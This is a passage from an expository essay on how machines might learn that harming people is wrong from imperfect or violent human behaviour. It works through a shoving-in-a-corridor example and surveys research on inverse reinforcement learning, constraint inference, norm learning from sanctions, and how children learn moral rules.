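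The last column of the table suggests a simple remedy, which is to record who did what. If the same few people do all the shoving, the population is mixed. The record has to identify individuals, so a crime rate or anonymous footage isn't enough.

Sweden has such a record in its national registers, which Falk, Wallinius and colleagues used in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime* (2013) to study violent crime convictions between 1973 and 2004 among the 2.4 million people born from 1958 to 1980. The concentration in the title is much closer to what a mixed population would produce than to what we would see if everybody had the same small chance of offending. Convictions are an imperfect measure of acts, and the police may watch people they have caught before more closely. The registers also can't show what the other 99% would do for a larger gain or in a war,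 which is where the first two rows of the table differ most.

Separating the groups gives a more accurate picture of what people want, but it doesn't determine which group the machine should learn from. In the table's second population, choosing the larger group gives the answer most people would hope for, but the same rule would choose the indifferent group in a corridor where 94% of people were indifferent.

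### Who decides which demonstrations are bad

Good demonstrators are scarce and expensive, so engineers have developed methods for machines to learn from poor ones. These methods look promising for a machine that has to learn from violent people, but each method needs some way to tell good behaviour from bad. Where that distinction comes from determines whether the machine learns that harm is bad or assumes it from the start.

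Without labels, a learner in effect treats common behaviour as good. Kim and colleagues point out that methods like maximum-entropy IRL tend to assign more reward to what demonstrators do often, even when it isn't the best thing to do. Their method avoids this by setting a limit for each demonstrator, but the designer then has to judge the demonstrators before the learner can.

**Grouping by values.** *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what a value means from how much each person cares about it. For each value on a given list, experts compare pairs of options and say which serves it better. The machine infers how much weight each person gives each value from that person's choices. In the paper's example, a short route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for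 sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the short route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway.

The method could describe a society in which some people care about harm and others don't. But it assumes that nobody prefers to work against a value, so the lowest weight it allows is 0, which means indifference. That assumption makes sense for choosing routes, but for harm it rules out cruelty. If "not hurting people" were on the list, the sadist would receive a w of 0 instead of −3, and the machine would predict that he shoves 12% of the time, instead of 73%, when he loses 2 units by shoving.

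A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to groups. Each person compares pairs of behaviours, first by their own preference and then by how well each behaviour serves each value. The algorithm looks for clearly distinct groups whose value systems predict their members' preferences well. The researchers chose comparisons over plain observation because rewards learned from observation may separate the best behaviour from everything else without ranking the rest. A machine trained on observation might learn that waiting is best but not that stabbing is worse than shoving. In the paper's simulated societies, the method learns how much each group cares about values that someone else chose, and it does not judge which group is better.

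**Ranking.** A person can also put demonstrations in order from worse to better, and the learner looks for a reward that rises along the ranking. It can then aim for something better than anything it has seen. Suppose the ranker compares a crowd in which 5% shove with a rougher one in which half do. The average rewards of the two crowds differ by 0.45 × (w − 2), and the usual model of comparisons says that

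P(ranker prefers the gentler crowd) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.45 × (w − 2))).

If rankers prefer the gentler crowd nine times out of ten, w is 6.88, and if they prefer the rougher crowd as often, it is −2.88. The footage is the same in both cases, so the sign of w comes entirely from the rankers. Their judgement is also human behaviour, but a machine that uses it is learning from critics rather than from the people in the corridor. Kim and colleagues add that ranking breaks down when demonstrators are equally good at different things, so it would be hard to rank a thief who is gentle against a bully who is honest.

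A variant called D-REX needs no ranker. It trains an imitator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to its behaviour, and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. If 5% of people shove, noise leads to more shoving and the learner learns that shoving is bad, but if 95% shove, noise leads to more waiting and it learns that waiting is bad. The method works if the demonstrators are better than random, but the machine was supposed to learn whether that is true of a violent crowd rather than assume it.

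A machine can learn what to avoid from recordings of things going wrong. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses collisions in this way. The robot learns to give a low value to moves that lead to a crash, but the crashes are left out of the data from which it learns how to drive, so that it doesn't learn to copy them.

A collision is easy to detect, and the designers had already decided that it was bad. People, however, fail when they don't achieve what they were trying to do. A mugger fails when the victim gets away, and a pickpocket fails when the victim notices. A machine that learned from these failures would get better at mugging and picking pockets. It would need somebody to label a successful mugging as bad before it could learn that it was.

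**Watching people improve.** Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, let demonstrators supply the label themselves. Their method watches someone who is still learning, and assumes that each change in behaviour moves in the direction that increases that person's own expected reward:

new policy = old policy + step size × direction of greatest improvement.

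If a boy shoves less often as he gets more practice in the corridor, an observer can treat that improvement as evidence against shoving. His early mistakes also help by showing the observer situations that an expert would avoid. Unlike a ranking, this method requires no outside judge. But the person improving sets the standard, which may be a harmful one, as when an apprentice burglar gets better at burglary.

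**Labelled rewards.** Schwarzer and colleagues trained a system on behaviour paired with known rewards. It found near-optimal policies even from very bad demonstrators, as long as different goals led to recognisably different behaviour. By that reasoning, even a person who reliably did the opposite of what they wanted could be a good source of information. This is possible because the system can learn from the reward labels what the behaviour meant.

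**Confidence weights.** Another approach estimates how far to trust each demonstrator, or each action, and gives more weight to the better ones. Many such methods assume that most of the data are good, or that bad behaviour is random. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, drop both assumptions. In their model, every demonstrator mixes the same two kinds of behaviour in different proportions:

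record of person i = a_i × good behaviour + (1 − a_i) × bad behaviour,

where a_i is the person's level of expertise. The algorithm doesn't know the levels or which actions are good. It trains a classifier to guess which demonstrator produced each action. If some actions come mostly from one set of people and others mostly from another, the classifier's guesses reveal the two kinds of behaviour. The algorithm then alternates between estimating how likely each action is to be good and re-estimating each person's expertise.

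Pan and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that walk, run or swim. Each of six demonstrators combined the actions of a fully trained controller with those of a half-trained one. When the demonstrators' share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90%, the algorithm classified more than 99.9% of actions correctly. When no demonstrator took good actions more than 15% of the time, the algorithm did much worse at first, and on one of the four robots fewer than half of the actions it marked as good were good. After a second stage, in which the robot practised and the algorithm revised its labels, between 88% and almost 100% of the actions marked as good were good. A four-legged robot that learned from these mostly bad recordings scored 5,932, compared with an average of 1,816 for the recordings.

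This means that good behaviour needn't be in the majority, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from a violent world. But the algorithm can mistake good behaviour for bad and bad for good. If we swap "good" and "bad" in the formula and replace every a_i with 1 − a_i, it fits the records equally well. Suppose one person in the corridor waits 95% of the time and another waits 20%. Either waiting is good and their levels of expertise are 0.95 and 0.20, or shoving is good and the levels are 0.05 and 0.80. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same reversal in planners and rewards, and here it arises in an ordinary engineering problem.

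Pan and colleagues deal with this problem by asking an expert to check a few of the algorithm's labels. If most of those are wrong, the algorithm reverses all its labels. They asked the expert five questions in their main experiments, and found that one worked about as well. The algorithm therefore needs very little outside help, though it can't do without it.

One answer is enough because the demonstrations contain only two kinds of behaviour, which everyone shares. But people go wrong in more ways than that. Someone may be honest in business but violent at home, or kind to neighbours but cruel to strangers. If honesty and gentleness vary independently, an expert who confirms that fraud is bad hasn't told the machine whether violence is good or bad.

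## Inferring a prohibition from what people refrain from doing

Even people who harm others pass up most opportunities to gain by doing so. A pickpocket on a crowded train takes a wallet without hurting its owner, although a hard blow might have got him the watch as well. Inverse constraint learning treats such restraint as evidence of a rule. Given people's goals, the learner predicts what they would do without constraints and compares this with what they actually do. If they never take certain actions that would help them reach those goals, it infers a rule against those actions. Nobody has to label any behaviour as bad, whereas someone must when a machine learns from violent or selfish demonstrators.

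The rule it infers is a constraint, a limit that holds however large the gain. The w of 4.94 in the corridor is a penalty, which any gain above 4.94 outweighs. A constraint can represent how many people think of serious harm, as something they would not do for any gain.

### Profitable actions that nobody takes

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, gave an early version of the argument. If a demonstrator could have reached the goal more cheaply and didn't, the cheaper path must have been unsafe. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation of probabilities. They assume that the observer knows the reward R. Under a set of constraints C, a path that breaks C has probability 0, and any other path follows the maximum-entropy formula

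P(path) = exp(beta × R(path)) / Z(C)

where the sum Z(C) now covers only the paths that C permits. Adding a constraint removes terms from this sum, which makes every remaining path more probable. The constraints that best explain the record are therefore

C* = the C that maximises P₀(paths that break C), provided that no recorded path breaks C

where P₀ is the probability of a path when there are no constraints. In words, the learner forbids whatever people would have been most likely to do and never did.

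Suppose the observer of the corridor assumes that people care only about the 2 units of time, with a beta of 1. Without a constraint, waiting adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum and shoving adds exp(2) = 7.39, so Z is 8.39. Someone indifferent to harm then refrains with probability 1/8.39, or 0.119. Under a constraint against shoving, everyone refrains. Each instance of refraining is therefore about 8.4 times more likely under the constraint than under indifference. Three instances favour the constraint by 590 to 1, and ten by 1.7 billion to 1.

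Refraining is stronger evidence of a prohibition when people have more to gain from the act. If shoving saved 8 units, a single refusal would count nearly 3,000 to 1 against indifference, compared with only 1.14 to 1 if shoving lost 2 units. Scobee and Sastry saw the same effect when simulated travellers crossed a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. Their algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for that goal would have made the move even without the ban. Similarly, most people never have anything to gain from torturing a stranger, so not doing it is weak evidence that they would refuse if they did.

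Without a safeguard, the calculation forbids everything that nobody did. If no one in the footage hopped down the corridor, a ban on hopping would make the footage more probable. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding one simple constraint at a time, starting with the one that explains the most, and stopping when the next would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another version, which subtracts a penalty for the size of the constraint set. By setting the threshold or penalty, the designer decides how much unexplained avoidance justifies a ban.

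The learner also needs to know what people want before it can recognise restraint. Scobee and Sastry ran a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned how people crossed the same space when it was empty. The algorithm then detected the obstacle, but wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. In the corridor, the cardboard cut-out could provide a similar baseline, because how people behave around it shows how much they want to get past.

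### A prohibition or a price

An observer needs many more refusals to distinguish a constraint from a finite penalty on shoving than to distinguish it from indifference. Someone with a w of 4.94 waits 95% of the time, so each refusal is only 1.05 times as likely under a constraint as under that penalty. It would take more than forty such refusals to match the evidence that one refusal provides against indifference. Larger gains help here too. If shoving saved 10 units, a person with a w of 4.94 would refrain only 0.6% of the time, and one refusal would favour the constraint by 158 to 1.

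But some people do shove. A hard constraint against shoving gives it a probability of zero, so a single shove reduces the likelihood of the whole record to zero, even if thousands of people waited. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. It could not learn a ban on killing from a record of the whole world, because that record contains murders. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested several later methods and found that when the demonstrations included violations, the trained machines broke the true constraint more often and earned less reward by permitted means.

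One repair is to make the constraint soft. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, define

reward with the constraint = reward without it − penalty

and estimate the penalty with maximum-entropy IRL. In the corridor the penalty comes out as 4.94, which is simply w again. The repair has turned the prohibition back into a cost. Glazier and colleagues intend this, because their example is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. In their simulated grids, an ordinary move cost 4 units and a violation cost 50, so a traveller would do better to make a detour of twelve moves than to break a rule, but not a detour of thirteen. That is a reasonable way to represent a speed limit. Applied to killing, it implies that a large enough gain would justify it.

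To get hard limits back, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a probability that the action is forbidden:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − s)/s))

where s measures how widely rewards vary. An action with no penalty gets 0.27, and one with a penalty equal to s gets 0.5. When they counted anything at 0.6 or above as forbidden, their method did about as well as Scobee and Sastry's. But s grows with the stakes, so the same penalty for hurting someone could count as a prohibition in a quiet office and fall below the threshold on a battlefield.

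The other common repair is to add a noise term, which keeps the prohibition but assumes that people break it at some fixed rate. With a rate of 5%, this fits the behaviour in the corridor exactly as well as the penalty does. The two predict different behaviour only when the gain from breaking the prohibition changes.

| Account of the restraint | Shove when it saves 2 units | When it saves 5 | When it saves 10 |
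|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cost, with a w of 4.94 | 5% | 51% | 99% |
| Prohibition with 5% lapses | 5% | 5% | 5% |

This inference depends on how the lapse rate is set. If the designer fixes it at 5%, each refusal favours the prohibition over indifference by 8 to 1, and each shove favours indifference by about 18 to 1. The evidence would still favour the prohibition in a crowd where 40% of people shove. If the designer lets the learner fit the lapse rate instead, a prohibition can explain any crowd's behaviour, including that of a crowd where 88% shove because nobody cares.

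Strictness also causes trouble over long sequences of actions. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) point out that some methods judge a path by multiplying together the probabilities that its steps are safe. A path of twenty steps, each 95% likely to be safe, then has only a 36% chance of being safe, so the machine avoids almost anything unfamiliar. A large reward can also make a path attractive even when some of its steps are doubtful. Papadopoulos and Vouros propose scoring each step by both its expected reward and its safety, so that a machine that has taken a doubtful step still has a reason to return to safe behaviour. By the same logic, a robot that has already jostled one person should still try to avoid jostling the next.

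### Limits shared by people with different aims

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, state the general problem without assuming a particular model of noise. The learner looks for a policy π that solves

maximise J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every candidate constraint c

where J(π, r) is the total reward the policy can expect, J(π, c) is how much it can expect to violate c, and π_E is the demonstrators' policy. The algorithm finds the best-paying policy that the current constraint allows, then picks the constraint that best separates this policy from the demonstrators, and repeats. In the corridor, the first policy always shoves. Since people rarely do, the algorithm picks shoving as the thing to limit.

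The machine only has to be as safe as the demonstrators, so one shove by a demonstrator no longer ruins the calculation. But the limit then works as a quota. If 5% of people shove, the machine is allowed to shove 5% of the time too. If shoving saves more time in some situations than in others, the machine will get the most reward by using its whole quota where shoving saves the most.

With only one task, the learner also tends to forbid whatever the demonstrators had no reason to do. Kim and colleagues use a kitchen to explain the remedy. Someone who makes toast never touches the sink, so a learner that saw only toast-making might infer a ban on sinks. Someone washing up uses the sink, which rules out that ban. Neither of them breaks the plates. The multi-task version therefore looks for one constraint that fits everybody:

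choose c to maximise the average over tasks k of J(π_k, c) − J(π_E,k, c)

where π_k is the best policy for task k under the current constraint and π_E,k is the policy of the people who demonstrated that task. For this version, the learner considers only constraints that the demonstrators satisfy on every task.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the demonstrators never did. A learner trained on a single task inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate learners and combining their answers didn't work either. A single learner trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze.

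This approach suits moral prohibitions because they apply to people whatever they want. Immanuel Kant called such commands categorical. A commuter, a courier, a child racing a friend and a thief running from a shop all use the corridor for different reasons. If each would gain by shoving and none does, no single aim can explain their restraint. Observing a variety of people also helps rule out personal explanations, such as a liking for standing still.

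Moral prohibitions have exceptions, however, and a learner can mistake an exception for proof that there is no rule. Most people never cut anyone open, but surgeons do it routinely. If the learner's only relevant feature is "cuts a person", observing one operation will make it rule out a prohibition on cutting people. It needs features for consent and medical purpose before it can find a rule that surgeons also follow.

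The mathematical conditions for finding the exact constraint are also demanding. Kim and colleagues show that the learner needs as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are combinations of situation and action, and that every demonstrator must have stood to gain by breaking the constraint. They consider this too demanding. Under their weaker guarantee, a learner that has seen enough tasks will on average be about as safe as the demonstrators on new tasks of the same kind. This doesn't cover different kinds of tasks, so a machine that had only watched people run ordinary errands would have no guarantee of behaving safely in a war.

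All of this assumes that the learner knows each person's aim. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, note that if the learner is wrong about the aim, it can learn too broad a prohibition, because it mistakes harmless differences in behaviour for restraint. If the people in the corridor are in no hurry, an indifferent person waits half the time, and ten refusals favour a prohibition by only about 1,000 to 1 instead of 1.7 billion to 1.

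*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by making no assumption about the demonstrators' aims. Its learner treats mixtures of the safe behaviour it has seen as safe. In the paper's tests, methods that tried to infer rewards often learned unsafe policies. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to such mixtures may do very badly at a new task. It would also be cautious only because it keeps to familiar behaviour, and would not have learned what is wrong with the rest.

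### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to infer shared constraints and individual aims together. They simulated two types of traveller on a small grid, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. Given 20 unlabelled paths, the algorithm repeatedly estimated which type had made each path and what each type liked, and marked squares as forbidden when ruling them out made the full set of paths more probable. Its mean squared error in identifying the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods.

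Recognising two types of traveller contributed little to that improvement. Over 50 runs, the error averaged 0.0267 when Shah and colleagues made the algorithm treat all the travellers as one type and 0.0233 with two types, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The algorithm also wrongly marked some ordinary squares that nobody had visited as forbidden. Both types of simulated traveller disliked water and were unable to enter it, so the experiment could not show whether the algorithm can distinguish a shared prohibition from a shared dislike, or, in the corridor, people who think they must not shove from people who would rather not.

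Researchers can also study prohibitions without examples of anyone breaking them. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) trains a model of how the world responds to actions, then uses it to simulate small changes to what the demonstrators did. The paper proves that if a demonstrator took the best permitted path, any alternative with a higher reward must break a constraint somewhere. The learner therefore treats these higher-reward alternatives as examples of forbidden behaviour.

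In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas the new method learned overlapped with the true ones by an average of 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method scored 0.425, even though it also had recordings that might include violations. On five simulated robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with the earlier method, but it also earned less reward on three of them. These results are encouraging for learning about harm, because no one has to get hurt to provide the data. But the method assumes that the reward is known, and the proof assumes that demonstrators never miss a better permitted option. If a woman waits in the corridor because she is reading her phone and hasn't noticed a gap, the learner may conclude that walking through the gap is forbidden.

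Even with ideal data, the learned constraint may cover more than the harm itself. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider someone driving through a forest. A driver who never hits a tree also never gets into a position from which hitting one is unavoidable. Forbidding those positions as well as the crash would not change how the driver behaves, so an observer cannot tell from safe driving whether the driver objects to both or only to the crash. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set, which contains every state from which failure can no longer be avoided.

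The size of that set depends on the demonstrator's abilities. In simulations with about 200 pairs of starting points and goals, the learned forbidden area around an obstacle was bigger for a car that turned slowly than for an agile one. In the corridor, people who never knock anyone over also avoid sprinting towards bystanders, because they couldn't stop in time. A learner would infer a ban on sprinting, which a robot that could stop instantly would obey needlessly. A ban learned from very agile people would cover little more than the collision itself, so a heavy robot would have to allow for its own stopping distance.

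This resembles the earlier problem of telling whether people object to shoving a bystander or to seeing the bystander injured, except that here the learner attaches the objection to something that comes before the harm. People avoid driving drunk and leaving loaded guns near children, so a learned list of prohibitions would mix these risky acts with the deaths people are trying to prevent. Qadri and colleagues suggest watching demonstrators with different abilities and keeping only what all of them avoid. For example, sprinters and people with walking frames can safely do different things near a bystander, but both groups avoid colliding with the bystander.

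### Why people hold back

Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviour that is either infeasible or prohibited, and their method does not distinguish the two. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 metres per second squared because its engine can't. The difference may not matter to an engineer, but it matters a great deal for a machine that is supposed to learn that harm is wrong. People also hold back for reasons other than inability or prohibition.

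| Why someone doesn't shove | Evidence that would count against this explanation |
|---|---|
| It was impossible | Other people in the same position manage it |
| It was unprofitable | The person still waits when shoving would save much more |
| The person never considered it | The person still waits after seeing someone else do it |
| The person feared punishment | The person still waits when sure that nobody will find out |
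| The person thought it was wrong | The person shoves once one of the other obstacles is removed |

Violations show that an act is possible. If nobody ever shoves the bystander, an observer can't tell whether people choose not to or are unable to. One successful shove shows that others in the same position could have done it and chose not to. This evidence can't support a hard constraint, because a single shove rules one out.

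An observer can mistake people's failure to think of a harmful option for a strong objection to harm. If everyone were indifferent to the bystander but only 5.7% of people ever thought of shoving, the observer would again see 5% shove and infer a w of 4.94. Showing people that shoving works might reveal the mistake, if the rate then rose towards 88%. But seeing someone get away with it could also raise the rate by suggesting that the guard is lax and that other people don't mind. And some people may not think of shoving because they learned long ago that it was wrong, and the prohibition now keeps them from noticing any temptation.

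Deterrence is the hardest rival explanation to exclude, because in most places the law punishes the same acts that people condemn. Suppose 5% of people shove the bystander while a guard is on duty, and 40% do so when certain that nobody will find out. The w inferred from the unguarded corridor is 2.41, so the other 2.54 of the original 4.94 came from fear of the guard. A machine that attributed the full 4.94 to concern for the bystander would overestimate how much people care. If the rate stayed at 5% without the guard, fear of the guard could not explain the restraint.

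Comparing guarded and unguarded corridors isn't enough, since a manager may have posted guards where there had been trouble. People might then shove more in the guarded corridors, which would make it look as if guards encouraged shoving. The observer needs cases where the guard is absent for a reason unrelated to people's behaviour, such as illness, and where people know the guard is absent. Private behaviour is also hard to record, because people who see a camera know they may be watched, and a hidden camera raises ethical problems. Even good evidence of private behaviour may be misleading, because someone whom parents or police punished in the past may keep obeying out of habit.

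Private behaviour can't completely settle the matter either. A man who faints at the sight of blood will not stab anyone, however large the reward or small the risk of discovery. His restraint would pass every test in the table, even though he might not object to someone else doing the stabbing.

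## Punishment, condemnation and remorse as evidence

The man who faints at the sight of blood reveals more about his view of stabbing when he sees somebody else do it. He may shout, call the police or refuse to speak to the attacker again. The attacker may hide the knife, or apologise and pay the hospital bill. Responses like these made Russell optimistic about the written record, which is full of people getting upset at what others do.

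### An act and the response to it

A learner can draw on how others respond to an act as well as how often people do it. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, lists unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays among the ordinary ways people wrong each other. These are common, but people resent them. Hopping down a corridor is rare, and nobody minds. A learner that only counts acts may conclude that leaving debts unpaid is fine and hopping is forbidden. It can avoid both mistakes if it also records how others respond.

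Suppose a learner wants to know whether people in the corridor share a norm against shoving. After one shove and the response to it, Bayes' rule gives

odds of a norm = prior odds × P(shove | norm) / P(shove | no norm) × P(response | shove, norm) / P(response | shove, no norm).

If 5% of people shove where there is a norm against shoving and 88% shove where there isn't, a single shove counts nearly 18 to 1 against the norm. If companions also rebuke 60% of shoves where the norm exists and 2% where it doesn't, a rebuke counts 30 to 1 in favour of the norm. The shove and the rebuke together then favour the norm by 1.7 to 1. If the companion says nothing, the incident counts 43 to 1 against it.

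People seem to reason similarly. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, recruited 200 Americans to read about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a walker who drops crumpled paper. About fifty people per story judged how likely it was that a norm existed at each stage. Their belief in the norm fell when someone broke it, and rose again if a stranger asked the offender to put things right. For littering, the best model allowed norms to affect both what people want and, separately, what they do. Its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.93, compared with 0.77 for a model that used desires alone. For the trays, the two models did equally well.

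The second signal matters most when an act is common. In a rush-hour crowd, for example, 80% of people might shove despite a norm against it, while 88% would shove without one. The shoving alone hardly distinguishes the two cases. But if onlookers object to six of ten shoves, those ten incidents favour the norm by nearly 8 million to 1, provided the onlookers react independently.

Different people's reactions are evidence of different things. The bystander's cry shows that the shove hurt, but it doesn't establish that the shove was wrong, since people also cry out at the dentist and burglars object to being arrested. An objection from a companion with nothing at stake is better evidence of disapproval, especially if objecting takes some courage. The strength of a reaction is also evidence. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle suggests that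 children learn to tell strict rules from mere habits by noticing how severely people respond when someone breaks them.

The shover's behaviour can help explain the 5%. If people who lose their temper apologise 70% of the time and indifferent people do so 10% of the time, one apology favours a lost temper over indifference by 7 to 1. Apologising takes little effort, so paying for the bystander's broken glasses is stronger evidence of remorse, particularly if nobody knew who broke them. A man who checks for cameras before he shoves someone expects other people to object, but he may not think shoving is wrong.

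Silence is harder to interpret. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) points out that people's right to confront an offender depends on their relationship to that person, so a stranger may disapprove but say nothing. It therefore distinguishes what observers would do from what they should do. It also separates the offender's feelings from the observers', since an offender may be proud of an act that observers condemn.

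To learn from punishment, condemnation or remorse, an AI still has to assume something about how people's values lead to these reactions. A fairly mild assumption is enough, namely that people who object to something generally mind it.

### Machines that learn the rules of a group

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) tested how much a machine can learn about norms just by watching others comply with them. In their simulation, agents eat apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from another agent's territory and a duty for cleaners to clean the river. A fourth agent watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. For each one, it calculated how probable the others' actions would be if they were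 pursuing their own interests while obeying that norm, then used Bayes' rule to update its belief that they were following it.

The learner assumed that the others shared a set of norms and knew what they were. This made learning very fast, whereas methods without such a model can need millions of steps. By the end, the learner had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. When the others followed just one norm, only 6% were real. Some of the false norms overlapped with true ones, while others were accidents. For example, the learner inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. It also gave a probability of only 0.4 to a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

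These experiments included no rebukes or punishments. Oldenburg and Tan note that sanctions would add both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to obey it. An unpaid cleaner's complaint, for instance, would have shown that the farmers were failing in a duty. The learner's motive came from its designers, who made it strongly averse to breaking any norm it believed in. This motive also allowed useless norms to take hold. When three learners started with no norms and watched one another, they converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose.

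Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn from punishment. The agents can zap each other with a beam, and every agent can see a record of all the zaps. Each agent trains a classifier to predict whether the group would zap somebody in a given situation. The agent receives a bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts disapproval and a penalty for zapping when it doesn't.

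In one game, the agents plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Agents with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they collected more reward in total, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. But some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early and zapped those who didn't help, the classifier learned to label planting blue as approved.

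Punishment can also remove the evidence it provides, because nobody punishes agents for something they have stopped doing. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning, the group's rewards rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that the agents may have forgotten how to respond to behaviour they no longer saw, and that the behaviour then came back. They solved this by stopping the classifier's learning after a fixed time. A machine in a peaceful town has a similar problem, because it may never see how the neighbours would react to a murder. Malle argues that people have to be taught the rules about behaviour that doesn't occur.

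Punishment is itself a kind of harm, which creates a more basic difficulty. The agents also zapped one another to compete for berries, and the classifier counted those zaps as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues think the first pattern it learned may have been simply that agents zap anyone who might take a berry they want. Similarly, a fine and a robbery both take money from someone who would rather keep it. A learner that can't tell them apart might treat a robbery as evidence that people disapprove of carrying a wallet. Onlookers usually sympathise with the victim of a robbery, which helps distinguish the two if the learner can recognise sympathy. The researchers specified which events in the simulation were sanctions and treated every unused chance to zap as approval, but doing either with people would be a serious oversimplification.

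Language models have trouble with this kind of evidence too. *Reading the Room* (2026) explains that people often enforce norms by going quiet, avoiding someone or leaving them out, without saying which rule the person broke. It found rules enforced this way especially hard to learn by observation. In *NormGym* (2026), agents built on language models improved their beliefs about a norm most after breaking it themselves, less after seeing others break it, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. An agent that learned about harm this way would have to hurt somebody before it learned much.

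### How children learn from so little evidence

Children learn from far fewer examples than most machines do. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, report that parents rarely explain moral rules to young children and mostly say "no!" or "don't!" Yet children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules, and adults distinguish harm they intend from harm they only foresee, though they are rarely taught to.

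Nativists argue that experience alone could not produce moral knowledge, so much of its structure must be innate. The best-known defender of this poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in ethics is John Mikhail, who models his account of moral thinking on Noam Chomsky's theory of language, as Phelan explains in a review of Mikhail's *Elements of Moral Cognition*. If nativists are right, a machine watching the same behaviour as a child might not learn the same rules, because it would lack what the child was born with.

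Shaun Nichols, the philosopher whose book May reviewed, replies that the evidence is richer than it looks. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, rely on a result from statistics called the size principle. May illustrates it with a friend who picks one of several dice, with between six and ten sides, and rolls it twelve times without getting anything above five. Every die could have produced those rolls, but the six-sided one is about 460 times as likely to have done so as the ten-sided one. In general, if examples come at random from the cases a rule covers,

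P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of cases the rule covers)^n

where n is the number of examples. The narrowest rule that fits therefore gains ground with every new example.

This could explain why people learn rules against doing harm more readily than rules against allowing it. Suppose bystanders in the corridor are as likely to fall because nobody warned them about a wet floor as because someone shoved them. If a child starts out thinking a rule against shoving and a rule against letting people fall are equally probable, then hears five rebukes, all for shoving, the rule against shoving becomes 32 times as probable as the other. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which people who saw examples of someone causing an outcome extended the rule to other ways of causing it, but not to failing to prevent it. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*,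 Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that people can infer such a rule from a single example. They suggest that people have already learned that most rules concern acts, and so expect new rules to as well.

Partington and colleagues tested whether people use the size principle to work out whom a rule applies to. They told 480 adults about an island with two groups, then showed them four members of one group doing something, such as wearing a ribbon, and said each time that it was against the rule. When that group made up 20% of the population, adults applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time. When it made up 80%, they did so 48% of the time. Adults were sensitive to group size, but they applied the rule to the other group much more often than the size principle predicts. A learner who followed the principle and had no initial preference between a rule for one group and a rule for everyone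 would have done so about 0.1% of the time in the first case and 29% in the second. Among 120 children, those aged five and six applied the rule to the other group more often than adults did, at 66% of the time even when all the examples came from the 20% minority.

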